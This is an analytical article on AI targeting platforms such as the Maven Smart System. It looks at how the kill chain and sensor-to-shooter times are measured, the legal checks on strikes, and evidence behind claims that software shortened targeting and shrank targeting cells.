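# AI targeting platforms and the time from detection to strike

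## The steps from detection to strike

A targeting platform is software that gathers data from many sensors, shows possible targets in one interface, proposes weapons and records approvals. Two prominent examples are the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US armed forces, and Delta, which Ukrainian forces use in their war with Russia. Such platforms mainly use narrow AI models, each built for one task such as recognising vehicles in video. More recently, they have also used large language models, the general-purpose text models behind chatbots.

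The attraction of AI targeting platforms is their speed. According to an enthusiastic article on Sandboxx, an American military news site (*Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*), Maven finishes in minutes a process that used to occupy hundreds of people for hours or days. Armed forces call this process the kill chain. It runs from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The sensor-to-shooter time is the time from a sensor's first detection of the target to the firing or arrival of a weapon. It can be shortened by faster typing or by less checking, and a total in minutes does not show which.

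### One vehicle through six steps

The six steps of the American kill chain are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a targeting doctrine manual for all the US services, sets out each step's inputs and required outputs. Suppose the target is a lorry carrying a missile launcher.

In the find step, a drone's camera records the lorry and an analyst watching the feed notices it. Staff then decide whether the object needs action now, can wait for the planners, needs more watching, or is not a target, in which case they discard it or add it to a list of protected sites. In the fix step, they turn more sensors on the lorry to identify it positively, locate it precisely enough for the weapon, and estimate how long it will stay within reach. In the track step, they keep a sensor on it from then on. If the lorry drives into a wood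 and the drone loses it, the staff will probably have to repeat the fix and perhaps the search.

Officers make most of the decisions in the fourth step, confusingly named "target". They confirm that the lorry meets the commander's criteria and that the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may open fire) permit a strike. They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon, clear friendly aircraft and troops from its path, and obtain approval. The Joint Chiefs concede that so many requirements can slow this step. In the next step, "engage", a headquarters passes the order to an aircraft or a battery, whose crew must receive it, understand it and fire. Someone then assesses whether the weapon hit, what it damaged and whether to strike again.

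The steps can overlap. A crew whose aircraft carries both a camera and a missile may complete the first five alone, with a much shorter approval. More often, several groups share the work. James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American mission supporting Ukraine, describes the usual route in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point: a sensor crew reports upward, an intelligence section validates the report, a headquarters sets its priority, an operations or fires cell assigns the weapon, and the order travels back down. A drone crew may read out the coordinates, send a screenshot to a staff section, and rely on soldiers there to type the same figures into several systems in turn. Each handoff takes time, and the lorry may leave while the report is still on its way. Heather Penny, an F-16 pilot cited by Sandboxx, recalls fighters circling for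 hours in past Middle Eastern wars while they waited for permission to release a weapon.

The lorry is an example of dynamic targeting, in which forces strike targets they find or choose during ongoing operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. Deliberate targeting covers known targets that planners have either scheduled for attack or prepared to attack on call. Bridges and command bunkers are usually deliberate targets. The distinction depends on timing, so the same object can fall into either category, and an attack that planners prepared in advance may still go through the six quick steps on the day.

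The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to both, but they accept that staff may know less about a dynamic target before the strike. They count a target as fully developed once the intelligence on it is sufficient for the operational and legal requirements. The person who decides what is sufficient therefore has considerable discretion, and may have to decide quickly, before the target moves.

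### The checks and the law behind them

Three legal duties govern the decision, as listed in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) casebook on the law of war. Distinction limits direct attacks to fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker expects. Precautions require the attacker to take all feasible measures to spare civilians. The treaty text on precautions is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the primary source for Queguiner's inventory of the attacker's obligations. The article requires constant care in military operations and requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target.

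Positive identification serves the principle of distinction. Analysts identify an object from characteristics such as its shape, its electronic emissions and its response to friend-or-foe signals. For the lorry, they have to rule out that what looks like a launcher is a crane or a load of pipes. In dynamic targeting, this happens in the fix step, before anyone has chosen a weapon. A mistake can go unnoticed through every later step, because those steps assume the identification is correct.

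The no-strike list also supports the principle of distinction. Each American regional command keeps a list of places that its forces may not attack, including hospitals, schools, religious sites, dams and refugee camps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), since replaced by a later edition, required staff to check every target against the latest version of the list before an attack. Sites can be listed for policy reasons as well as legal ones. In a reservation printed with NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), one member state stresses that striking a listed site therefore does not always violate the law.

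A school can also lose its protection and may become a lawful target if fighters store weapons in it, though normally only the regional commander or a delegate could change its status. The 2015 instruction waived that requirement when intelligence confirmed the military use and time was short, or when troops were taking fire from the site. The check will not flag a school that is missing from the list or recorded under its former use.

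The collateral damage estimate bears on proportionality and precautions. An analyst works through five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within the weapon's range of effects?
3. Would a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. How many civilians is the attack likely to kill or injure?
5. Is that harm excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does the decision have to go to a higher commander?

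The first question repeats the test of distinction, the third is a precaution, and the fifth is the test of proportionality, which the commander has to judge. In 2015 the fifth question included a casualty cut-off set for the operation. If the estimate exceeded it, the strike counted as sensitive and went up for review. The Pentagon has since dropped the cut-off from its doctrine. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued in Defense Daily that such a figure forces discussion of how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

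The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned commanders not to treat the method's values as ground truth and said that the estimates go out of date. Before a strike, commands were to make sure that the imagery behind an estimate was no more than 90 days old, or 180 days with a waiver if nothing suggested that the area had changed. The Joint Chiefs also cautioned that automated tools for the estimate depend on accurate plots of the no-strike sites. If a school is plotted in the wrong place, both the no-strike list and the estimate will therefore be wrong.

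Legal review covers all three duties. The staff judge advocate, the command's military lawyer, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the commander makes the decision. US doctrine requires that a lawyer be immediately available. The duty to take precautions continues after approval, so the commander must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the lorry is no longer a lawful target.

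How much checking the law requires depends partly on the time available. The Joint Chiefs defined feasible precautions as those practicable given the information reasonably available at the time and all the circumstances. A platform that can search a no-strike list in a second makes that search feasible in almost any strike, but it does not make it more feasible to watch a building for a day to see who goes in.

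### What the clock measures

People use "kill chain time" to mean several different intervals. An intelligence unit may count from detection to report, while an artillery unit may count from the report's arrival to the first round. Commanders who care about the result count from detection to impact, which includes the weapon's flight time and sometimes that of the aircraft carrying it. General John Jumper, who led the US Air Force's campaign for faster strikes, counted from when a sensor spots the target to when a shooter locks on to it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter*. Andreasen proposes that exercises measure the time from detection to a *correct* engagement decision. A fast strike on the wrong target would score well on all the other measures.

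Figures from wars before 2017, when the Pentagon launched Project Maven, measure different parts of the process. In the 1991 Gulf War, a newly discovered target could wait a day or several days for an attack, according to StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2003), a commentary column. During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, images from a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft went to two bases in the United States and back to Italy before anyone decided to send a fighter. In the U.S. Air Force's *Warfighting integration, cyberspace expands service's reach*, General Peterson said this took 4.5 hours, not counting the fighter's flight. In the same campaign, more than a dozen nations voted on possible targets, and approval took an average of 14 days for each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003).

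By the Iraq war of 2003, the times were far shorter. The Los Angeles Times' *The Eyes and Ears of War* reported that commanders identified targets and sent out bombing orders within minutes. StrategyPage put the time to hit a target at 20 minutes in good cases and nearer an hour in most. The two accounts are compatible because the first covers the time until the order and the second covers the time until the strike.

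War on the Rocks records a joke among air crews of Jumper's era that a strike within an hour took skill and one within ten minutes took a madman. Single-digit minutes later became routine, according to the same article. In Aviation Week's *Kill chain timeline now down to 'single digit minutes'*, a US Air Force colonel was already promising a single minute. Strikes within minutes therefore predate the AI platforms, at least where an armed aircraft was overhead and its crew had permission to fire. Testing a claim that AI has cut hours to minutes requires comparing strikes of the same kind, measured over the same interval.

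### An invented strike of 60 minutes

The following figures are invented. They assume that the stages run one after another and that software speeds up three of the five.

| Stage | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 5 min | 1 min |
| Identification | 10 min | 2 min |
| Approval | 20 min | 20 min |
| Weapon choice | 10 min | 1 min |
| Flight | 15 min | 15 min |
| Total | 60 min | 39 min |
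| Approval's share of the total | 33% | 51% |

A supplier could accurately describe this one improvement in three ways. The time from detection to report falls by 80 percent, from 5 minutes to 1. The time from report to launch falls by about 43 percent, from 40 minutes to 23. The time from detection to impact falls by 35 percent.

Approval takes as long as before, but it now makes up half of the total, up from a third. If a commander now wants the strike done in 30 minutes, the flight takes 15 and the software takes 4, which will hardly shrink further, so approval would have to fit into 11. Major General Daniel Leaf, the US Air Force's director of operational capability requirements, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2003 that if an aircraft is 20 minutes away, no data link will produce a nine-minute kill chain. The remedy is to keep a weapon close by, as the Air Force did when it armed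 its Predator drones. In the example, a drone already overhead removes nearly all the flight time and cuts the total to about 24 minutes, 83 percent of which is approval. Jumper's goal of ten minutes would leave 6 for approval.

A headquarters can shorten approval by delegating it to a junior commander or by setting in advance the conditions under which crews may fire. If it does neither, approval gets faster only because the same people spend less time on each target. The table presents the cut in identification time from 10 minutes to 2 as a gain in efficiency, but distinction between military targets and civilians depends on identification, and an analyst may have used some of those eight minutes to question whether the target was correctly identified.

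### Speed and delay

The military case for speed starts with moving targets. In 1991 Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove off before American aircraft could attack. Accounts differ on which step was too slow. Peterson recalled that the Air Force could see and track the missiles but could not get the information to a commander in time to authorise a strike, while Air & Space Forces Magazine blamed the time it took to locate the launchers.

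A slow force is also more exposed to attack. The longer a drone has to circle over a target, the more chances the enemy has to shoot it down, and then the search starts again. Andreasen reports an exercise in Germany in which a platoon-sized Ukrainian element halted an American armoured brigade, whose crews saw parts of the fight but could not pass the information on quickly enough. He is arguing that the US Army should buy Delta, and one exercise proves little about a war, but the slower side could plausibly be destroyed before it can strike. Delay can also kill civilians if the lorry's missile is aimed at a town.

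Much of the time that the Air Force set out to remove, which Leaf called administrative, had no protective value. He compared two training flights in which pilots had to find a target that had just appeared. British Harrier pilots, guided by voice from one landmark to the next, took about 10 minutes to see it. F-16 pilots who received the location and description over a simple data link needed less than one minute, and nobody had used the Harrier pilots' extra nine minutes to check anything.

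The case for delay is that it leaves time to catch errors. A second analyst may look at the image, someone may telephone the unit that made the report, or a family may walk out of the building next door. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction of 2015, a trained imagery analyst would determine what a nearby building was used for and whether people could live in it "if time permits". In a hurried strike, that check is among the first to be skipped. In their 2018 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs encouraged commanders to automate targeting where possible, but warned in the same appendix against the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise.

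Delay can also reduce accuracy, since a street that was empty when the analyst made the estimate may be full an hour later. For urgent targets, the Joint Chiefs advise staffs to coordinate and decide as much as they can beforehand. This keeps human judgment in the process but moves it earlier, when there is time to argue. The commander then depends on nothing important having changed since, so somebody still needs a few minutes before the strike to check.

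## The Maven Smart System

Project Maven, the Pentagon AI programme begun in 2017, still supplies the models that recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System (MSS) is the platform on which soldiers see the output of those models alongside data from many other sources, and act on it.

The distinction comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its authors also saw unpublished Palantir documents. Other writers, including Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, treat the platform as the same technology under a new name. Keeping the two apart helps in testing claims about speed, because a better recognition model and a better interface save time at different points.

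### From drone video to a command platform

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones had recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never viewed. Cameron Stanley, a former head of the project, became the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer in January 2026. In a public demonstration of MSS, he recalled that people who stared at a screen for 16 hours a day got tired and missed things, so the project used AI to direct their attention (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, said that Marine colonel Drew Cukor drove the daily work and had much of the vision behind the later platform (Tech Policy Press, *Project Maven and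 the Age of AI Warfare*).

Google was an early technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took its place shortly afterwards. In 2022 the Biden administration split responsibility for Maven between two bodies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, took over the recognition models. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the MSS licences and managed the functions that work with text.

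The platform then spread through several contracts. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year agreement worth up to $480 million. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, expected it to bring MSS to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a function such as transport. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. NATO acquired its own version in March 2025, according to *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware).

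Larger sums in the press refer to other things. Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026) reports that the Army's $10 billion agreement with Palantir, signed in July 2025, covers all the company's products for up to ten years, and that the Army calls the figure a maximum it is not obliged to spend. The Tom's Hardware headline gives a figure of $13 billion, but the article describes no Maven contract for that amount.

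Officials describe the software's ownership in conflicting ways. A Marine Corps message quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* describes MSS as a government-owned, contractor-operated commercial platform whose data and interfaces belong to the Defense Department. In his demonstration, Stanley introduced it as Palantir's software-as-a-service product. Ownership could affect who may inspect the software and who may change it.

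### The March 2026 memo

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a program of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. A program of record is a formally approved acquisition program with a place in the Pentagon's long-term budget, so it depends less on finding new money each year. Feinberg also promised rigorous testing and clear lines of accountability. His memo required oversight of MSS to move from the NGA to the CDAO within 30 days and put all MSS contracts under the Army's agreement with Palantir.

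The move to the CDAO went ahead, and by August the office had an MSS program director, Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). In November the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order on terminology. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) still lists MSS among the programs the office supports.

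Public reporting up to 24 November, however, contains no official confirmation that MSS had become a program of record. In August, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options". On 24 November, nearly eight weeks after the deadline, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) still described a directive to make MSS a program of record. Feinberg had allowed officials to adjust the timetable if a task threatened to disrupt the service, so a delay would not necessarily breach his order.

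Pentagon spokespeople also declined to tell Vincent who was running the programme. An anonymous source said that Solsbury no longer ran it. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, objected that the person in charge of a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail".

Funding was also uncertain. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion to expand access to MSS. CSIS's figure of $2.3 billion includes the Joint Fires Network, a separate battle-management platform. In November the government was still running on a stopgap funding bill due to expire on 11 December, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk*.

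Use of the platform grew regardless. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 people were using MSS, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In May 2025 it had just over 20,000 users, a figure that some articles still repeated a year later. Palantir says the number doubles every six months. The rise from 20,000 to 50,000 fits that rate almost exactly, but the next doubling took about eight months.

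Most of these people probably do not choose targets. According to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), the Marine Corps opened MSS to all its commands on 1 October 2026 and has replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application. Stanley wants the platform to also cover supply chains, budgets and unit readiness, as he explained in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

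### A target on the screen

Suppose that a drone's camera again films the lorry carrying a missile launcher, and that the headquarters receiving the video uses MSS. The video is one of many feeds. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's book. Such sources can include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written documents. MSS places them on a single map before anyone has made a decision.

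A recognition model trained on labelled images then examines the video and draws a yellow box around anything it finds that resembles a military vehicle. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The two colours probably rest on different kinds of evidence. A model can recognise a launcher by its shape, whereas the no-strike zones presumably come from the no-strike list and would include any errors in it.

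An analyst has to judge whether the label in the yellow box is right. CSIS says that human analysts remain responsible for validating what the models find, and that MSS makes this quick. In Stanley's demonstration, three mouse clicks turn the object into a "detection" and move it into a workflow. An analyst may study the image for a long time before clicking, or barely look at it. Radar or signals data for the same place can be opened without leaving the map, which makes a second check easier, but the public descriptions don't establish that the software requires one.

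The validated lorry appears on a board called the Target Workbench. There, operators approve or reject targets and order them by priority, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that summarised an excerpt from Manson's book. At this stage people apply the commander's criteria. If they approve the lorry, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel.

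All three measures concern the attacker's efficiency. None accounts for the danger to people near the lorry, which could make a slower aircraft with a smaller bomb the better choice. CSIS writes that the interface also includes information about civilian populations so that an operator can take them into account, but it does not list civilians among the constraints by which users compare options.

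Next, the user selects a weapon and orders the strike, and MSS sends the order on. The rules of engagement and the commander's delegations, which are set outside the software, determine who may give that order. The published accounts of Stanley's demonstration mention neither a military lawyer nor an estimate of civilian harm. Commands may still include both, since a demonstration at a company's conference would not necessarily cover legal review. One former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop that the video was an "extended Palantir commercial" that did not cover the platform's full scope and had led viewers to believe, wrongly, that AI was running the war in Iran.

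Finally, sensors watch the site and a person judges the damage. According to Klare, the platform has also been able to review damage reports and draw up new target lists within minutes since Palantir added Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, in late 2024. Operators may therefore receive a target list that software compiled from the results of the previous strike.

### Where the time went

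Stanley gives most of the credit to having everything in one place. Before MSS, he said, the work was spread over "eight or nine systems, where humans were literally moving detections left and right". The number is rough, since at another event he said MSS replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. With so many systems, staff had to do the kind of retyping that Andreasen describes. CSIS adds that analysts sometimes worked from pages printed at terminals in different places.

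Cukor has described how much of the day this took. Before these tools, he said in March 2026, his people spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. He was speaking loosely, but the proportion shows where the savings can come from. Take a job of 100 minutes, divided as he describes:

| | Collecting data | Analysing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 97 min | 3 min | 100 min |
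| Collection ten times faster | 9.7 min | 3 min | 12.7 min |
| Analysis instantaneous, collection unchanged | 97 min | 0 min | 97 min |

With these numbers, a platform that only moves data, without recognising anything in it, could cut the time the job takes by 87 percent without reducing the time the analyst spends thinking. This is the most favourable reading of MSS, and it seems right for the part of the process that consisted of retyping and fetching data.

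Recognition models also help by finding objects that no analyst would have seen. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. At that rate, Maxar would need about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year to keep up, however quickly the images reached them.

The models also change when the clock starts. Suppose the lorry enters the picture at 10:00 and an analyst notices it at 10:40. Timing from the analyst's report leaves out those 40 minutes. If a model draws a box around the lorry at 10:00 and timing starts there, the interval includes the wait for a person to look at the box. The new process could then be much faster than the comparison suggests. If the old figure was counted from the first image and the new one is counted from validation, the comparison makes the new process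 look faster than it is.

Officials at the NGA, which produced the recognition models, give those models more credit. They told Manson that computer vision raised the number of targets US forces could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models raised it to 5,000. Stanley's office, which runs the platform, emphasises the platform's role. Both accounts can be partly true, because finding more targets and handling each one faster both increase the daily total, but neither the agency nor Stanley has published figures that separate the two effects.

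### From hours to minutes

Versions of the claim that MSS has cut hours to minutes cover different intervals. Stanley told a Washington conference that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite imagery and now receive it within minutes, with possible targets already marked. Hvylya, drawing on Manson, writes that a single targeting cell can now detect and strike a target within minutes instead of hours. DefenseScoop writes, without naming a source, that the sensor-to-shooter time has gone "from hours to minutes or less". A review of Manson's book in The Spectator Australia mentions a Russian missile launcher in Ukraine that was destroyed within 18 minutes of being spotted.

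| Reported by | Start | End | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense One, citing Stanley | Wait for a new satellite image | Image arrives with detections marked | Hours to minutes |
| Hvylya, drawing on Manson | Detection | Strike | Hours to minutes |
| DefenseScoop | Sensor | Shooter, without an exact end point | Hours to minutes or less |
| The Spectator Australia, on Manson's book | Launcher spotted | Launcher destroyed | 18 minutes, no earlier figure |

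Stanley's version ends before an analyst has validated anything. It is plausible and useful, but a commander who receives a marked image in five minutes may still need an hour to decide what to do. The "or less" in DefenseScoop's version can hardly include the weapon's flight unless the weapon is already very close. Only Manson's version covers the whole interval from detection to strike, and Hvylya's summary of it doesn't give the number of strikes, an average or the type of target.

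The starting point of "hours" may also not apply to every earlier strike. StrategyPage reports that in 2003 US forces could already hit a new target in 20 minutes in good cases. The 18 minutes in Ukraine is only slightly faster, although the coordinates there may have had to pass from one country's forces to another's. The improvement is probably largest for strikes in which information had to pass through several headquarters and systems, and smallest where an armed drone was already watching the target.

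Daily totals also don't show how long each target took, because fifty teams that each complete 20 targets a day will reach 1,000 even if every target spends hours in a queue. It is also unclear what the NGA's figure of 5,000 a day refers to. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran, but they averaged about 340 a day over the first 38 days, based on Stanley's total of 13,000. Aircraft, munitions and the number of worthwhile targets all limit how many targets a campaign can strike, so the 5,000 looks more like the number the system can process in a day than the number anyone has struck.

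All these figures come from officials who run or use Maven, or from journalists who relied largely on such people, and none comes with a published log of timed strikes. The best-known assessment, of a series of Army exercises, compares staff sizes (about 20 people against more than 2,000) rather than time per target. Officers who used both the old systems and Maven describe a large difference, which lends the claim some support, but the size of that difference for a given kind of strike is not publicly known.

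The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar lack of measurement in Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors, data, weapons and commanders of all the services. MSS is part of that plan. According to a CSIS summary, the GAO reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide CJADC2 and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them. The GAO also found that the services duplicated each other's work, that rules on data were too restrictive, and that people knew too little about the lessons of earlier experiments.

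These criticisms concern CJADC2 as a whole and predate Feinberg's memo, which addresses some of the problems by making one office responsible for MSS. They are still relevant to the speed claims, because an organisation that has not defined its goals will struggle to measure its progress. In August 2026 Pentagon officials would not tell DefenseScoop how far the integration had progressed or whether every combatant command could use the latest technology through MSS.

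### Speed and rigour

CSIS argues that MSS can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" on the grounds that the interface lets people validate the labels that AI assigns. Cukor's proportions lend this some support. If analysts spent 97 percent of their time fetching data, a headquarters could remove most of that work and leave them more time to think. Having fewer people retype coordinates should also reduce typing errors.

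The argument depends on whether the headquarters gives the time it saves back to the analysts or asks them for more targets. The NGA's rise from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 suggests that much of the saved time went into more targets. Brigadier General John Cogbill, Central Command's deputy director of operations, told Manson that "shortening kill chains is universally good", a view that leaves little reason to give time back. CSIS offers no error rates or review times from before and after MSS, so its claim about rigour is a reasonable hope about how people will use the tool but not yet a finding.

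Critics doubt that people will use it that way. Klare cites Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, who warns that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Amaral does not measure this risk in MSS. Her concern applies most to the validation step, where the analyst sees a box the model has already drawn and has to find a reason to reject it.

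Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who headed the NGA until he retired in November 2025, announced that Maven would send commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with no human involved in producing or distributing it. Tom's Hardware reports that this would start in June 2026. Whitworth wanted to use the method "for everything, not just targeting". A commander would still have to approve any strike, but might rely on a report that nobody else had checked.

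An independent testing office could find out which side is right by planting wrong labels among correct ones and counting how many the analysts catch. Feinberg has promised rigorous testing, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 treats testing requirements as possible "blockers" that a new board can waive. Hegseth has also halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office, according to a Brennan Center for Justice report cited by Tom's Hardware.

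Officials have published how fast the software works but not how long the person approving a strike spends on each target. Whitworth has said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each, keeping up would take about 167 people working without a break. A cell of 20 reviewers doing nothing else could spend 72 seconds on each recommendation.

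## The twenty-person targeting cell

The claim that Maven lets about 20 people do the work of more than 2,000 comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters in North Carolina whose units deploy at short notice. The Corps developed the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The primary source is Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco writes that the Corps, using the system and a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history.

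### From an inflatable tank to live fire

Scarlet Dragon began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the Corps' headquarters and now runs three times a year, according to the U.S. Department of War. In the first live test, late in 2020, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images for an inflatable tank in the open on the Corps' base. The system passed the data to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. Brigadier General Cogbill, then the Corps' deputy commander, said in 2024 that this "digital target pass" had taken 743 minutes and now took less than one minute (Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*).

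Army Times gives no start or end point for the pass. The phrase seems to mean the time data took to get from the system that found the tank to the unit that fired, which would exclude the missile's flight and perhaps the approval. The 743 minutes are also a poor baseline, because they come from a first attempt to link new software to another service's launcher, and good strikes in 2003 already took only 20 minutes.

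Later exercises covered the kill chain from searching for targets to firing, including a step when soldiers rule out targets they may not lawfully attack. The exercises start with simulations and finish with live rounds against practice targets. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force have taken part, and NATO members joined in 2023.

Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so soldiers could try changes soon after the engineers made them. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the Corps at the start, judged the team by targeting efficiency and ignored the usual software milestones. Probasco says this freed the developers to change direction. It also means that the Corps' most quoted result measures targeting efficiency, which Kurilla had told the team to improve.

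### What "matched" measured

Probasco's two-sentence comparison gives no unit, number of targets or time per target. "Performance" could mean targets per day, minutes per target or the share of targets correctly identified. CSET's summary of *Building the Tech Coalition* uses the phrase "artillery firing efficiency", which is no clearer. If efficiency means output per person, a cell with a hundredth of the staff and the same efficiency would handle a hundredth of the targets. Probasco presumably means the same output from fewer people, and Army Times understood her that way, writing that 20 soldiers managed "the same workload".

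Her study is a much better source on how the Corps built the software. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. Under an agreement with CSET and a Johns Hopkins laboratory, the Corps shared MSS data and gave the team access to training. Probasco says that the details of the system's use were not her focus and would not be appropriate to publish. The comparison may well rest on good classified data, but readers cannot check it, and the Corps, which supplied the data, had an interest in the result.

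An older experiment with a planning program called CADET was far more explicit about what it compared. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) reports that teams of four or five officers wrote plans for five scenarios, spending about 16 person-hours on each plan. CADET drafted a plan in less than two minutes, and a person then spent about 20 minutes correcting it. The experimenters put both sets of plans into the same visual style and gave them to nine serving officers, who graded them almost equally. "Matched" therefore has a definite meaning in this experiment, although graded paper plans are very different from strikes.

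The Scarlet Dragon claim has become stronger as others have repeated it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of automation bias among West Point cadets and the general public, cites Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but she reports no such cut. The figure probably comes from the reduction in staff from 2,000 to 20, misreported as a reduction in time. Chad Wahlquist, a Palantir architect quoted by Sandboxx, speaks of 2,000 "intelligence officers" reduced to 20, though Probasco doesn't say what jobs the 2,000 held.

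### Who was counted

Probasco counts 20 people in the Corps' targeting cell. For 2003, she counts the 2,000 staff from whom the cell "benefitted", which sounds more like the wider headquarters that supported it. A fair comparison would either add the Corps' own supporting staff to the 20 or remove most of the 2,000.

The count of 20 also excludes the people who made and maintained the software. At least 21 companies worked on the system, and some interviewees put the number at 70. One contractor, ECS Federal, found and managed the others, and a second, MORSE, ran continuous tests. Palantir engineers sat beside soldiers during exercises and deployed abroad with the Corps. Thousands of people had already labelled images to train the recognition models, according to Will Roper, the former defence official who proposed the project, in Bloomberg's podcast *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s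 Mysterious AI Project* (2024).

Counting all this labour toward one cell would be unfair, since a trained model can serve fifty cells as easily as one. But the cell may depend from day to day on the engineers who travel with the unit. If they were needed to keep the system running during the exercises, the cell had more than 20 people.

### What an exercise leaves out

The first Scarlet Dragon test counted a missile strike on an inflatable tank as a success. That was reasonable for a test of the data link, but in war an inflatable tank is a decoy, and an enemy who put out a hundred of them would want the cell to fire at them. Probasco describes no opposing force that hides its vehicles, plants false ones or corrupts the data. She also mentions no exercise in which the cell loses its network or some of its people. Losing ten people would halve a cell of 20, while a headquarters with 2,000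 staff could carry on.

Bad weather alone can degrade the models. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that people in the Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and as little as 30 percent with snow, cloud or an unfamiliar type of object. These figures don't distinguish between tanks the model missed and other objects it called tanks. Newer models may do much better.

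A practice range also has no civilians living on it, so soldiers rehearse the legal filter there without anyone walking unexpectedly out of a nearby house. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. It reports that harm rose after Maven was introduced, though this does not prove that the software caused the rise. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, special operators in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it, and more than half of its detections were wrong even after they began to use it.

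The Corps has also used the platform in a real war, sending Ukraine "points of interest" from 2022. Each gave a possible target's approximate position, its elevation and the time of the sighting. Kraus reports that the Corps shared 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest. These numbers are good evidence that the cell could produce targets under wartime pressure. But Ukrainian forces carried out the strikes, so these totals do not cover the whole kill chain.

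### The targeteer's changed work

A targeteer is a specialist trained to analyse and validate targets. Previously, someone opened an image, searched all of it, listed what was there and reported the list to the command. Mark Munsell of the NGA told Bloomberg that algorithms should now do these steps. Without MSS, Army staff who coordinate artillery also lack easy access to satellite images. In the past, they had to request permission and match weapons to targets by hand.

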